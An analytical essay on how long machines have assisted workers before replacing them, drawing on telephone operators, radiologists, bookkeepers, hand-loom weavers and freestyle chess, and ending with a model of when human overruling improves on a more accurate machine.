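When dials arrived in a city, they replaced most of its young operators. But the telephone network kept growing elsewhere, and hotels, hospitals and large firms hired operators for their own switchboards, so the total number of operators fell by only about 5 percent even in the 1930s. The table alone could therefore suggest, wrongly, that dials helped operators during the 1920s and began to replace them in the 1930s.

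After the dial was introduced, operators still handled long-distance calls, enquiries and emergencies, and companies wanted experienced women for that work. The share of the telephone industry's operators who were aged 16 to 25 fell from 69 percent in 1920 to 28 percent in 1940.

Bessen's argument about demand gives little reason for optimism here. Telephone companies usually raised their rates after making the switch, so customers did not get the price cut that might have led them to make more calls. Even with a price cut, the extra local calls would not have needed operators.

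#### What happened to the women

Women are hard to trace through old censuses because most changed their surnames when they married, so Feigenbaum and Gross used family trees on a genealogy website to follow about 27,500 operators from one census to the next. They compared these women with similar working women from the same neighbourhoods, both in cities that switched and in cities that didn't.

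Ten years later, operators whose city had switched were 8 percentage points less likely to still be operators in the telephone industry, a reduction of about a third. The effect is smaller than the fall in jobs because most operators would have left within ten years anyway. Turnover was as high as 40 percent a year, according to AT&T memos. Women over 25, who were the most likely to have made a career of the job, did worst, and were about 7 points less likely to be working at all. Among operators of all ages who still had jobs, the switch raised the chance of having moved to a lower-paying occupation by about 10 points.

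Younger women who entered the job market later seem to have done much better. Among those with jobs, the share working as operators fell by 1.5 percentage points, but the share working as typists or secretaries rose by 0.5 points and the share in restaurant work rose by 0.8. Much of the secretarial growth came in local industries that had not employed secretaries before, which fits Acemoglu and Restrepo's idea that new tasks restore demand for labour. The youngest women more often took the restaurant jobs, which paid less.

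The best estimate is that the switch changed the share of all young women who worked by only 0.03 percentage points. But the 95 percent range runs from about −0.8 to +0.9 points, and the lost operator jobs amounted to about 0.7 points, so the data can't quite rule out that no other jobs replaced them. In the cities that the Depression hit hardest, young women's employment did fall after a switch, so recovery probably depended on other employers being able to hire.

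### Lift operators

Automatic lifts existed for about half a century before they replaced the people who ran them. Fox News, citing the broadcaster NPR, dates the invention to 1900 and says Americans took another five decades to feel comfortable using them.

If discomfort was the reason, whether this was an assisting phase depends on whether reassuring passengers counts as a contribution. Operators did not make an automatic lift travel any better, but the lift was of little use if passengers were too frightened to ride in it. Customers were in effect paying for a human presence, as they do at a concert. That preference turned out to be temporary, which weakens the case for expecting people's taste for human service to protect jobs indefinitely.

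Discomfort is probably only part of the explanation. Early push-button lifts could answer only one call at a time, which suited small buildings. A busy office tower needed several lifts to work together, and equipment that could coordinate them well became common only around 1950. Popular accounts also credit emergency telephones and other safety features, as well as a 1945 strike by New York's lift operators, which showed landlords the risk of depending on them. It is hard to say how much each factor mattered, so the fifty-year delay is poor evidence of how long people will refuse a machine that works well.

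After the operators' jobs disappeared, receptionists and security guards took over two of their tasks, greeting visitors and directing them to the right office, according to ECN (2019).

### Accountants and bookkeepers

Accountants are a common example of lasting help from machines. In Quiroz-Gutierrez's *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (2026), Christoph Herpfer, an economist at the University of Virginia, says people expected spreadsheets to wipe out accountants in the 1990s, but Excel took over the routine calculations and accountants moved into more complex advisory work. His account makes it plausible that the profession adapted, but he gives no employment figures, so it doesn't show how many jobs spreadsheets added or removed.

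*Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) has good figures for bookkeeping clerks and compares them with stock and inventory clerks, whose routine work computers also took over. Wages are hourly and adjusted for inflation.

| Occupation | Jobs in 1980 | Jobs in 2018 | Wage in 1980 | Wage in 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping and accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
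| Stock and inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

Multiplying jobs by wages gives a rough estimate of each occupation's total earnings. The total fell by about 5 percent for bookkeepers but more than doubled for stock clerks, even though the typical stock clerk's pay fell.

#### Why it matters which tasks go

Autor and Thompson's explanation assumes that everyone in an occupation must be able to do all its remaining tasks, and that anyone who can do a hard task can also do the easier ones. The hardest remaining task therefore determines who can enter the occupation.

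Suppose a stockroom job has two tasks, counting boxes and working out prices. All 1,000 people in a town can count boxes, but only 200 can work out prices. If software takes over the pricing, all 1,000 can do the job. Employers can fill more posts, and competition among workers holds down pay. If software counts the boxes instead, there are still only 200 candidates, and their pay rises because each can spend the whole day on pricing, which few others can do.

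The theory explains the wages more easily than the loss of bookkeeping jobs. In the stockroom, removing the easy task doesn't disqualify anyone who could already do the hard one. Autor and Thompson argue that as the work becomes more expert, fewer people are qualified for it. That could have happened if offices employed many clerks mainly to enter figures, whatever their job titles. But a simpler explanation is that each bookkeeper could now do more, and businesses needed only so much bookkeeping. Autor and Thompson acknowledge this possibility in a footnote, but their model excludes it by assuming a demand elasticity above one.

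Evidence for the broader pattern extends beyond these two occupations. Autor and Thompson compared American job descriptions from 1977 and 2018 to find which tasks 303 occupations had lost and gained. They rated how expert each task was by its vocabulary, treating rare, field-specific words as a sign of expertise. Losing easy tasks went with higher wages and fewer jobs, while losing expert tasks went with lower wages and more jobs. The number of tasks mattered separately, since occupations that gained tasks tended to grow. New advisory tasks could therefore have kept accountants in demand even as software took over their arithmetic.

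A tool can also move work from one occupation to another. *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations* (Bessen, 2016) gives the example of desktop publishing. Graphic designers used to send drawings to typesetters, mark corrections on the results and send them back. With the new software, designers could compose the pages themselves, so employers hired more designers and fewer typesetters. Spreadsheets may have had a similar effect in accounting, because an accountant who can update a whole budget in seconds has less need for a clerk.

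Bessen found signs of this across the American economy after 1980. An occupation with average computer use grew about 1.7 percent a year faster than it would have without computers. But occupations grew more slowly when other workers in their industry used computers, which reduced the net gain to about 0.45 percent a year. A study of only the people using computers would have missed most of the harm.

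### Radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans. He considered it "completely obvious" that AI would outperform them within five years, or ten at most.

The ten years have now passed, and Herpfer told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10 percent. Gans, who was in the audience in 2016, cites a record 1,208 training places in 2025 and an average income of $520,000, 48 percent more than in 2015. Consumer prices rose by roughly 36 percent over the same period, so real income rose by about 9 percent. In May 2026 employers were advertising 7,469 radiology jobs, about a fifth of which had been open for more than 60 days. CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study* reports official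 projections that radiologist employment will grow by 5 percent between 2024 and 2034, compared with 3 percent for all occupations.

Hinton said in 2025 that he had been speaking only about image analysis, and that he expected radiologists to work with AI. His original forecast covered both how well machines would read scans and how many radiologists hospitals would need. The employment figures refute the second part but provide little evidence about the first.

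#### What kept them in work

Demand is the most obvious cause. Americans are getting older and more of them have health insurance, and radiologists' caseloads rose 25 percent between 2018 and early 2025. AI added to demand by making scans cheaper and quicker to produce, as Bessen's model describes, but an ageing population would have needed more scans anyway. Pay is also high partly because hospitals can train new radiologists only slowly, since a residency often takes five or six years.

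American law also protects radiologists' jobs. Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurance programmes, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading, so they would require a doctor even if a machine read scans perfectly. If radiologists kept their jobs only because of that rule, the assisting phase would already be over, regardless of how many were still employed.

Some programs for detecting abnormalities in medical images have neither replaced radiologists nor made them faster. In Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026), Curtis Langlotz of Stanford says that these programs can slow down radiologists, who have to work out which of the flagged findings are real.

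Herpfer prefers another explanation. Besides reading scans, radiologists advise other doctors and monitor patients, and some carry out procedures. He argues that when AI takes over some of the reading, they spend more time on this other work. This may matter a great deal in future, but it doesn't fit the past decade well. If AI had freed radiologists from reading scans, they would probably be reading fewer of them. But Jeff Chang, a former emergency radiologist who co-founded an AI company, describes colleagues burning out because the number they must read each year keeps rising.

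#### The second reader

Breast screening offers a better test of what AI adds, because two radiologists commonly read each mammogram in Europe. A clinic can therefore give one reading to a machine and keep a doctor involved. Blackstone (2026), in *AI Reads First*, reports on a Swedish trial with 105,934 women in which AI read the images first. Radiologists did 44 percent fewer readings and the screening found 29 percent more cancers, without more false alarms. If each mammogram would otherwise have had two human readings, the average fell to:

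2 × (1 − 0.44) = 1.12

This counts as an assisting phase, since doctors with AI did better than doctors without it. The AI also replaced nearly half of their reading work. *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial* (Yesil, 2026) reports that a trial with 700,000 women at 30 British sites is now testing whether software can replace the second reader.

While radiologists are scarce, hospitals can use the time saved to clear their backlogs. A November 2026 market report from the data company MedScout, summarised by Imaging Technology News, finds that hospitals are buying AI to add capacity, not to replace the people who read scans, and that insurance payments largely determine which tools spread. MedScout is not neutral, because its customers include companies that sell to hospitals, but the finding fits the shortage. With 44 percent fewer readings per patient, however, the number of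 patients has to grow by about 79 percent to keep the amount of reading work the same, so the shortage could turn into a surplus even if the software doesn't change.

WKNO's *How AI is reshaping radiology* (2026) describes new "AI-native" practices that claim to make radiologists more efficient. If Oks is right that redesigning services displaces more people than automating tasks, replacement is more likely to start in these practices than in hospitals that add AI to their existing routines.

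Past imaging technology is a weak guide to how long AI will keep helping radiologists. Wu (2026), in *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI*, points out that earlier advances mostly gave radiologists more to see, whereas AI can begin to interpret the images itself. Ten years of growth show that Hinton was wrong about the date, but that is too short a time to show that radiologists will always be needed.

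### The occupations of 1950

Bessen's census count is useful because it starts from a full list of 271 occupations, including many that no one cites as examples. Lift operators were the only occupation lost mainly to automation. According to Fox News, 32 others had disappeared by 2010 because demand fell, and five because technology had made them obsolete. More than 230 survived in some form.

Few occupations disappeared, partly because most contain many tasks and machines usually took over only some of them. Growing demand could then make up for the lost work, as it did in nineteenth-century weaving, even though machines took over 98 percent of the labour needed per yard of cloth.

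Forecasters often overlook the difference between automating most of a job and automating all of it. In 2013 Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, with a group of machine learning researchers, judged that existing technology could fully automate 37 occupations, including accountants and loan officers. Three years later, Bessen found that it had not fully automated any of them. Three years is a short time in which to test this, and Bessen accepted that future AI might do better.

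The census count also understates automation's harm to workers. It lists telephone operators as an occupation that survived, omits hand spinners because machines had replaced them long before 1950, and ends just as mobile banking began to reduce the number of tellers.

Some of the results also depend on Bessen's judgment. The Census Bureau merges occupations that become too small, so he had to examine each one that had been renamed or absorbed and decide why it had shrunk.

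### Why the famous cases mislead in both directions

People who write about automation usually choose examples to make a point. Suppose that of 100 machines introduced into workplaces, 30 helped workers before replacing them, 30 replaced them immediately, and 40 are still helping. One writer warns readers that the help doesn't last, and another reassures them that it does. Each cites half of the cases that support their argument and a tenth of the others.

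| What happened | All machines | Cited as a warning | Cited as reassurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help, then replacement | 30 | 15 | 3 |
| Immediate replacement | 30 | 3 | 3 |
| Lasting help | 40 | 4 | 20 |

Help followed by replacement makes up 68 percent of the first writer's examples, but its true share is 30 percent. The second writer's examples are 77 percent lasting help, compared with a true share of 40 percent. Both writers describe real cases accurately. Immediate replacement is nearly absent from both lists because it fits neither writer's story.

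Radiology would get much less attention as a case if a prominent scientist had not confidently predicted the profession's end. Such a public failed forecast makes a more memorable story than an occupation that shrinks without anyone having predicted it.

Economists skew the sample in another way, because to measure a machine's effect they want one that does a single well-defined job and arrives on a known date. Feigenbaum and Gross studied telephone operators partly for these reasons, and they note that local operators' jobs disappeared more abruptly than most jobs now at risk are likely to. The best evidence on replacement may therefore come from unusually sudden cases.

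How a case is classified can also depend on when it is studied. In 2016 Bessen cited bank tellers as a growing occupation and suggested that the cash machine might be typical of automation. The case could reasonably have counted as lasting help then, but with another decade of data it looks like help followed by replacement. Radiologists and accountants could follow the same path, while telephone operators' work is very unlikely to return, so early counts will tend to overstate how often help lasts.

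## How long assistance lasted and what ended it

How long a machine seems to have helped workers depends on the start and end dates chosen. Nobody measured when weavers or bank tellers stopped adding anything to what the machines could do alone, so the table uses employment as a proxy. It counts the period of assistance from the year the first helpful machine came into commercial use, or from the earliest figures after that, to the last year before employment began its lasting fall. Some of the halving times assume that employment fell steadily between the years with data.

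| Work | First effect | Later effect | Assisting phase | Time for employment to halve | What ended the phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-loom weavers, Britain | Machine spinning gave them cheap yarn | Power looms took over weaving | 51 years (1780–1831) | About 10 years | Missing capability arrived; machine became cheaper |
| Horses, United States | Railways created more short-distance hauling | Motor vehicles took over hauling and farm work | At least 80 years (1840–1920) | About 20 years | Missing capability arrived; machine became cheaper |
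| Bank tellers, United States | Cash machines made branches cheaper to run | Customers banked by phone | 41 years (1969–2010) | About 25 years, if the official projection is right | Banks redesigned the service |
| Cotton mill workers, United States | Cheaper cloth greatly increased sales | Mills met demand with fewer people | Over 100 years | Unknown, but jobs fell about 95% from 1958 to 2011 | Demand grew too slowly |
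| Local telephone operators, United States | Dials replaced them | Replacement spread to more cities | None | Almost at once in most cities that switched | There was no phase to end |
| Radiologists, United States | AI took over some reading while demand grew | Not yet known | About 10 years so far | – | It has not ended |

These lengths also credit machines with growth that had other causes. For example, American horses multiplied partly because farmers settled more land.

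Dating the phases by pay instead of employment changes their length. Allen (2016), in *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom*, puts the weavers' golden age at 1793 to 1814, which would end their phase 17 years earlier than employment data does. Bookkeeping clerks' wages rose between 1980 and 2018 while their jobs disappeared, so that period counts as 38 years of help if measured by pay and none if measured by employment. The length also depends on the starting date. The tellers' phase lasts 41 years if it starts in 1969, the year Brookings gives for the first American cash machine, but 25 years if it starts in 1985, when there were 60,000 of them.

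The employment rule can also misclassify replacement as help. It would do so for telephone operators, whose national number grew during the 1920s while dial telephones were replacing them city by city.

### What ended the help

Weavers and horses lost their work once machines could do it more cheaply, which can happen while the machines are still slower. Allen estimates that a good hand-loom weaver passed the shuttle across the loom about 65 times a minute, averaged over the working day. The first commercially successful power loom, which William Horrocks patented in 1803, ran at about 35. It could compete because mills ran it for 12 to 14 hours a day, paid women less than hand-loom weavers earned, and used the new dressing machine, which let one woman and an assistant run two looms.

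Machine spinning had raised weavers' pay, which also made the power loom profitable sooner. Allen calculates that at the prices of 1800 to 1814, a mill owner could earn a 15 percent return with a loom that made 38 passes a minute. If weavers had earned only a building labourer's wage, hand-woven cloth would have been cheaper, and the power loom would have needed about 64 passes a minute to break even, a speed he dates to 1822.

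Irish linen supports this. Power looms needed only minor changes to weave linen, yet Irish manufacturers still used hand looms in the 1840s, when labour was very cheap. Power weaving spread there after the Famine reduced the workforce and wages rose. Allen also suggests that the power loom might never have been invented without the golden age. That is harder to accept. High wages explain when the loom became profitable better than why anyone tried to build it, because Edmund Cartwright started work on his loom in 1784 and spent about £30,000 on it, much of it before the golden age began.

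Some replacements had to wait for a missing capability. Early power looms needed a way to dress the warp, and early tractors couldn't do a farm's lighter jobs. In other cases, workers lost jobs even though machines still couldn't do everything they did. Bank tellers lost work because customers no longer needed to visit a branch. Cotton mills still needed people, but they needed fewer once sales grew more slowly than output per worker.

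Some of these changes gave more warning than others. Weavers' pay had more than halved by 1820, at least a decade before their numbers began to fall. The dressing machine came even earlier, in 1803. In the mills, an economist could have noticed that each price cut brought fewer extra sales. Redesign was the hardest to foresee. Brookings notes that the Check 21 Act helped make it possible to deposit cheques by phone. The law dates from 2003, seven years before teller numbers peaked, but anyone reading it then would also have had to foresee the smartphone to predict phone deposits.

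The economist Brad DeLong expects AI to raise demand for software engineers and some doctors in the short to medium run. In *The Vibe-Horsing Coal-&-Steam Revolution of the 1700s*, he warns that over longer periods any set of tasks could be lost to machines, as the work of horses was, once people's basic needs are met and substitutes mature. He gives no dates.

### Why replacement took so long

Almon Strowger invented the automatic telephone switch in 1889. AT&T installed its first dial telephones in 1919 and replaced its last manual exchange in 1978. Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, examine why AT&T finished automating 89 years after the switch was invented, even though the company was rich and well informed and made its own equipment.

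Part of the first 30 years went to ordinary engineering, since in AT&T's early tests automatic switching brought no real savings over manual switching. But connecting calls was tied to nearly everything else the company did. Operators timed calls and wrote the billing tickets. Callers asked for exchanges by name, and they couldn't dial a name until AT&T added letters to the dial. The company also had to replace telephones and directories, teach customers to dial, and get regulators to approve new prices.

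Feigenbaum and Gross model this by assuming that a firm saves money on each task it automates and also saves when it does connected tasks the same way. Suppose switching a call and billing for it together cost $1 before any savings. Automating either task saves 10 cents, and doing both manually or both automatically saves 15 cents.

| What the company automates | Cost per call |
|---|---|
| Neither task | 100 − 15 = 85 cents |
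| Switching only | 100 − 10 = 90 cents |
| Both tasks | 100 − 20 − 15 = 65 cents |

The machine is better at switching, but the company loses money if it automates switching alone, so it has to change both tasks. AT&T had many more than two tasks to change, and the up-front cost of changing them all can outweigh the savings until the machines improve or the market grows.

Market size explains much of the delay in adopting dial telephones after 1919. A network with *Q* subscribers has *Q*(*Q* − 1)/2 possible connections, so 2,000 subscribers have about two million and 45,000 have over a billion. Manual switching therefore became unmanageable in big cities while it still worked well in small towns. By 1940, 98 percent of the 50 largest cities in the study had at least some dial service, compared with 7 percent of cities outside the top 500.

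AT&T was a regulated monopoly, so a competitive industry might have moved at a different speed. Britain took 64 years and Australia 79 to go from their first automatic exchange to their last manual one, but their telephone services were state monopolies.

Factory owners were also slow to use electricity well. The economist Paul David, quoted in the newsletter Faster, Please!, dated Edison's first central power stations to 1881. In 1919, electricity still supplied only just over half of the power in American manufacturing, according to *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999).

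The main reason was that the old factories still worked. They had long shafts and belts that carried power from a steam engine or water wheel to the machines. Many owners used electric motors to turn sections of the shafting, which left the layout much as it was. Giving each machine its own motor brought larger gains, because owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work, put up lighter single-storey buildings, and alter one department without stopping the rest. But few owners would demolish a usable factory to get these gains.

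In the 1920s, investment in new plants made the switch easier. Electricity had become cheaper, and industrial wages were 50 to 70 percent higher in real terms than a decade earlier, partly because mass immigration from Europe had ended. Electricity's share of factory power reached nearly 80 percent by 1929. After about three decades of growing by less than 1 percent a year, manufacturing output per unit of labour and capital grew by more than 5 percent a year.

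### A model of the transition to AI

Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, connect the length of the transition to the people who build AI. In their model, AI can perfectly replace one group of workers, such as routine coders, but not a second group, such as AI researchers, who both build AI and work elsewhere. The transition starts when AI is productive enough to compete with the first group and ends when it has taken over all their work outside the AI industry.

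Let *c* be the share of AI producers' labour costs that goes to the second group. If the two groups are equally important in the rest of the economy, AI's productivity has to grow during the transition by a factor of:

((1 + c) / (1 − c))^c

The formula gives no dates, so the last two columns of the table add two invented rates of progress.

| Share *c* | Required growth in AI productivity | Years if it doubles every year | Years if it doubles every five years |
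|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | None | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 1.7 times | 0.8 | 4 |
| 75% | 4.3 times | 2.1 | 11 |
| 90% | 14 times | 3.8 | 19 |
| 99% | 189 times | 7.6 | 38 |

At 100 percent, the transition never ends, because researchers are scarce and their pay rises as firms want more AI, which slows the fall in AI's price. If few of the workers who compete with AI can move into building it, most stay where they are and accept lower wages, which keeps them competitive for longer.

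The first group's wages fall throughout the transition, so even a long transition corresponds to the decline in the historical cases rather than to an assisting phase. Before the transition, firms in the model don't use AI at all.

The model also assumes that everyone finds work, that changing jobs costs nothing and that AI creates no new kinds of work. AI companies compete in the main version, but Jackson and Kanik find that a monopoly would slow the transition by charging more. The most doubtful assumption for a long forecast is that AI never learns to do the second group's work. If it did, the scarcity that slows the transition could disappear.

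### Which delays apply to AI

Some of the obstacles that slowed the adoption of dial telephones don't apply to AI. AT&T had to manufacture switches and rewire its exchanges, but a firm can start using a new AI model over the internet on the day of its release. Small firms can pay for only as much as they use, so they needn't wait decades as small towns did. AI can also speed its own adoption by doing the kind of surrounding work that delayed AT&T, such as writing the software that connects it to a firm's billing system or converting old records.

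Reorganisation is harder to speed up, because people have to agree on who does what. The think tank AEI draws this lesson for AI from AT&T's switchboards. Feigenbaum and Gross point out that firms adopted AI relatively quickly for detecting fraud and recommending products, which fit into existing routines, and more slowly for drug discovery, which involves many connected steps.

Trust and liability can also delay the adoption of a machine that works. Brookings attributes much of the spread of cash machines to a law that protected customers whose cards were stolen or misused. AI that gives medical or legal advice raises a similar question about who pays for mistakes, which faster computers won't resolve.

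Adoption has been fastest where these obstacles are small. Anthropic's engineers went from using code snippets from chatbots to using agents in about two years. They could test the code themselves, and no regulator had to approve the change. In radiology, by contrast, American insurance rules still require a physician.

Anthropic's figures on business use of Claude can't show how far adoption has spread, because a firm that used AI only to automate one minor task would count as entirely automated.

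Davidson guesses that AI would take about ten years to spread from 20 percent of economic tasks to more than 95 percent, which is much faster than adoption in either historical case. The share of Bell telephones with dials rose 28 percentage points during the 1930s, from 32 to 60 percent, and electricity gained just under 30 points in factories during the 1920s. AI's advantages make a faster pace plausible, but firms would still have to reorganise far more quickly than AT&T did to meet the ten-year estimate.

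### Why the past lengths don't give a forecast

Only three of the phases in the table have both a starting and an ending date, and they lasted 41, 51 and at least 80 years. It is tempting to conclude that AI will assist people for about half a century. But suppose these were three random draws from all such phases, and AI's phase were a fourth. The fourth would be equally likely to rank shortest, second, third or longest, so the chance of it falling between the shortest and longest of the other three would be:

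(3 − 1) / (3 + 1) = 50%

The real odds are even less certain, because the three cases are famous and different dating rules would change how long assistance lasted in each. Adding the telephone operators and the mill workers widens the range of durations to between zero and more than a century.

The length of AI's assistance phase also depends on how much of the delay comes from the machines and how much from people, and nobody knows that split even for the weavers. Suppose a phase lasted 50 years, half spent waiting for better machines and half waiting for firms, customers and laws to change. If machines improved ten times as fast and nothing else sped up, the phase would last 27.5 years. If nine tenths of the 50 years had been spent waiting for better machines, it would last 9.5 years.

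## What people add once the machine is the better performer

The assisting phase can continue after the machine matches human performance if a person who is worse than the machine overall still catches some of its mistakes. Chess is the longest test of this. The best program overtook the best player in about 2006, but people have kept entering tournaments in which they may use any program.

### Freestyle chess

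In freestyle chess, entrants could use computers, books or friends, and some let a program play without them. The PAL Group of Abu Dhabi sponsored eight such tournaments between 2005 and 2008. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won the first with three ordinary computers, beating teams that included grandmasters. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) gives their ratings as 1685 and 1398, far below the 2500 expected of a grandmaster.

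The winners explained their method in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). They prepared their openings thoroughly, usually picked no more than three candidate moves, and compared different programs' evaluations of each line. They also knew where each program tended to go wrong. Programs of the time could search only a limited number of moves ahead, and a person could sometimes see that a position would turn out well after that point. *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament* (Nickel, 2007) describes a team that beat a 32-processor machine this way, with an attack that depended on a sacrifice the machine's search found too late.

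It is less clear that teams were generally better than programs alone. Shoresh and Loewenstein (2025) write in *Modeling the Centaur* that teams consistently took first place in these tournaments. But Nickel (2007) reports in *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* that the same 32-processor machine, playing alone, came first of 112 entrants in the main stage but sixth in the final. Five of the ten finalists had qualified by running a program alone, roughly the same share as in the whole field. One player who tied for second in the final took part in only two of his games and left the rest to his program.

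The most direct comparison comes from a later event, described by its tournament director in *The Freestyle Battle 2014* (Nickel, 2014). After 18 of the 29 rounds, teams had won 24, drawn 59 and lost 13 of their 96 games against programs playing alone, for 56 percent of the points. They had played White, who moves first, in more than half of those games. They scored 65 percent with White and 44 percent with Black, so an even split would have given them about 54 percent. That is a lead of roughly 30 rating points, which luck could explain over 96 games. A team won the tournament (The Week in Chess, *Intagrand wins the Freestyle Battle 2014*, 2014), but 25 of the 30 entrants played wholly or mainly as teams, so a team was likely to win even without an advantage over the programs.

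*Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* compares the moves themselves, using a newer program to evaluate them. It covers 850 performances from the PAL tournaments and about as many by programs alone. Freestyle entrants produced 85 of the 100 performances that most often matched the newer program's preferred moves, but when performances were ranked by average error, they produced slightly fewer of the best ones than their share of the sample would predict. People probably added something between 2005 and 2008, but the evidence is weaker than the story of the two amateurs suggests.

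### When did people stop adding anything?

The 2014 tournament also included a private program running on unusually powerful computers. It won 4 games against teams, lost 4 and drew 22. By then, more computing power could apparently make up for the lack of a person. People may still have added something, because a good player might have improved that program too. Testing this would require comparing a team with the same program playing alone on the same computer. Kulveit's $1,000 test is instead about whether the money spent on the person would help more if spent on hardware.

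Commentators often give confident dates without separating these questions. The writer Gwern, quoted in avturchin's *Gwern about centaurs* (2018), says the partnership lasted "barely a decade" in chess, but offers no tournament results. A decade that started with the computer-assisted matches top players held in León from 1998 would have ended before the 2014 tournament, so his estimate is more plausible if the partnership started in 2005.

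Correspondence chess provides a longer record. Players have days to consider a move, and in recent decades nearly all of them have used programs. The figures up to 2022 come from the American correspondence league CCLA, and the later ones from two official reports, both titled *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani 2025, 2026).

| World final | Years | Share of games drawn |
|---|---|---|
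| 1st | 1950–53 | 26% |
| 10th | 1978–84 | 43% |
| 20th | 2004–11 | 68% |
| 25th | 2009–13 | 75% |
| 30th | 2017–19 | 93% |
| 32nd | 2020–22 | 88% |
| 33rd | 2022–25 | 93% |
| 34th | 2024– | 100% of games finished by August 2026 |

Winning has become even harder than these figures suggest. In the 32nd final, one player lost 13 of the 17 games that had a winner, according to *32nd ICCF WC statistics*. Without his games, 97 percent of games were draws. In the 33rd final, ten players shared the title, and all ten wins came because a former champion, Aleksandr Dronov, died during the event.

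The draws show that the best teams can no longer beat each other, but the people on those teams may still be contributing. If perfect play leads to a draw, even a team whose people help can't do better than draw against an opponent who makes no mistakes. No program played alone in these finals, so we can't tell whether one would have lost.

In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (Edwards, 2023), Jon Edwards, who won the 32nd final, describes an earlier game in which he found a better move than the programs did. They favoured a line that kept an extra pawn but led to a drawn ending, while his move led to a won one. He says that such chances became much rarer once programs began to use neural networks. In the 32nd final he still had a plan that went further ahead than the programs could search, but it needed more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, which would have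 let his opponent claim a draw.

In *Human Champion of Computer Chess* (2023), Edwards blames Russia's poor result in a team event mainly on sanctions that cut its players off from powerful computers. If he is right, hardware now matters more than the person using it. But three of the ten players who shared the 33rd world title were Russian, so weaker hardware evidently didn't stop them from drawing.

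People therefore seem to have gone on helping chess programs for some years after 2006, perhaps until about 2020, although extra hardware could have provided the same benefit by 2014. The period was probably much shorter in Go. Gwern estimates that it lasted at most a year, from AlphaGo's 2016 match against Lee Sedol, when the program lost one game after misjudging a position, to its defeat of Ke Jie in 2017. He infers this from AlphaGo's strength rather than from games between human-machine teams and programs, so his date for Go is even less certain than his date for chess.

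### Experiments outside chess

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. Each experiment measured the performance of a person alone, an AI system alone and the two together. On average, the teams did better than people alone but worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

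The results use Hedges' *g*, which divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of the scores. If scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a *g* of −0.23 means the team averaged 2.3 points lower.

| Experiments | Team compared with the better of person or AI alone (*g*) |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Choosing between given options | −0.27 |
| Creating text, images or other content | +0.19 |
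| Person better than AI | +0.46 |
| AI better than person | −0.54 |

Only 34 of the 370 results came from creative tasks, so the gain on those tasks could be due to chance, but the difference between creative tasks and decisions was statistically significant. The last two rows matter most for the assisting phase, and they show that teams did better than either the person or the AI alone when the person was better, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

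In one set of experiments, people sorted genuine hotel reviews from fake ones and judged bird photographs, with help from AI that was 73 percent accurate on each task. On the hotel reviews, people were 55 percent accurate alone and 69 percent accurate with the AI, so they made the AI's answers worse. On the bird photographs, people were 81 percent accurate alone and 90 percent accurate with the AI.

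Most of the AI in the 2024 analysis was not generative, so newer models might have made better partners. The same researchers tested this in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a second analysis that AI agents keep up to date. It covers 420 papers on generative AI, nearly all of them absent from the first analysis. Teams of people and AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.35). This shortfall is not clearly larger than the one from 2024, because the margins of error overlap, and it shrinks to *g* = −0.20 without the outlying experiments.

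That second figure rests on only 54 experiments, because most researchers still don't measure the AI alone. The comparison is also slightly unfair to teams, because the higher solo score in a small experiment is partly luck and tends to overstate how good that partner is. The analysis includes only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to publish, so many of the models in it are probably older than those people now use. But stronger models would raise the score of the AI working alone, so this delay gives little reason to expect better results for teams.

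More encouragingly, teams did better relative to the better partner alone when the person and the AI handled different parts of the work. Vaccaro and colleagues treat the benefit of dividing the work as a hypothesis, since those experiments may have differed in other ways too. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) likewise concludes that on decisions where the AI is stronger, people have repeatedly made the result worse unless someone designed the collaboration to prevent it. The Swedish breast screening trial used such a design, but it didn't test AI without doctors, so it can't show whether the doctors improved on the AI.

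### Knowing when to overrule

To improve on a machine that outperforms them, a person must be right in some cases where it is wrong and know which cases those are. Suppose a machine answers 2,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 95 percent right. A person checking its answers would get 85 percent right alone, and their mistakes are unrelated to the machine's.

The machine gets 100 of 2,000 questions wrong, and the person would get 85 of those right. She would miss 285 of the 1,900 that the machine gets right. They therefore disagree on 370 questions, and she is right on only 23 percent of them.

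| When they disagree, the person | Errors corrected | Right answers spoiled | Team's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never overrules | 0 | 0 | 95% |
| Overrules one time in five, at random | 17 | 57 | 93% |
| Always overrules | 85 | 285 | 85% |
| Overrules 80% of the time when she is right and 20% when she is wrong | 68 | 57 | 95.55% |
| Overrules only when she is right | 85 | 0 | 99.25% |

The fourth person is quite good at judging how reliable her own judgment is, yet she adds only about half a percentage point. The last row shows how much a less accurate person could add in principle.

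Let *m* be the machine's accuracy and *p* the person's. Let *h* be how often she overrules when she is right and the machine is wrong, and *f* how often she does so when the reverse is true. The team beats the machine only if:

h / f > m(1 − p) / ((1 − m)p)

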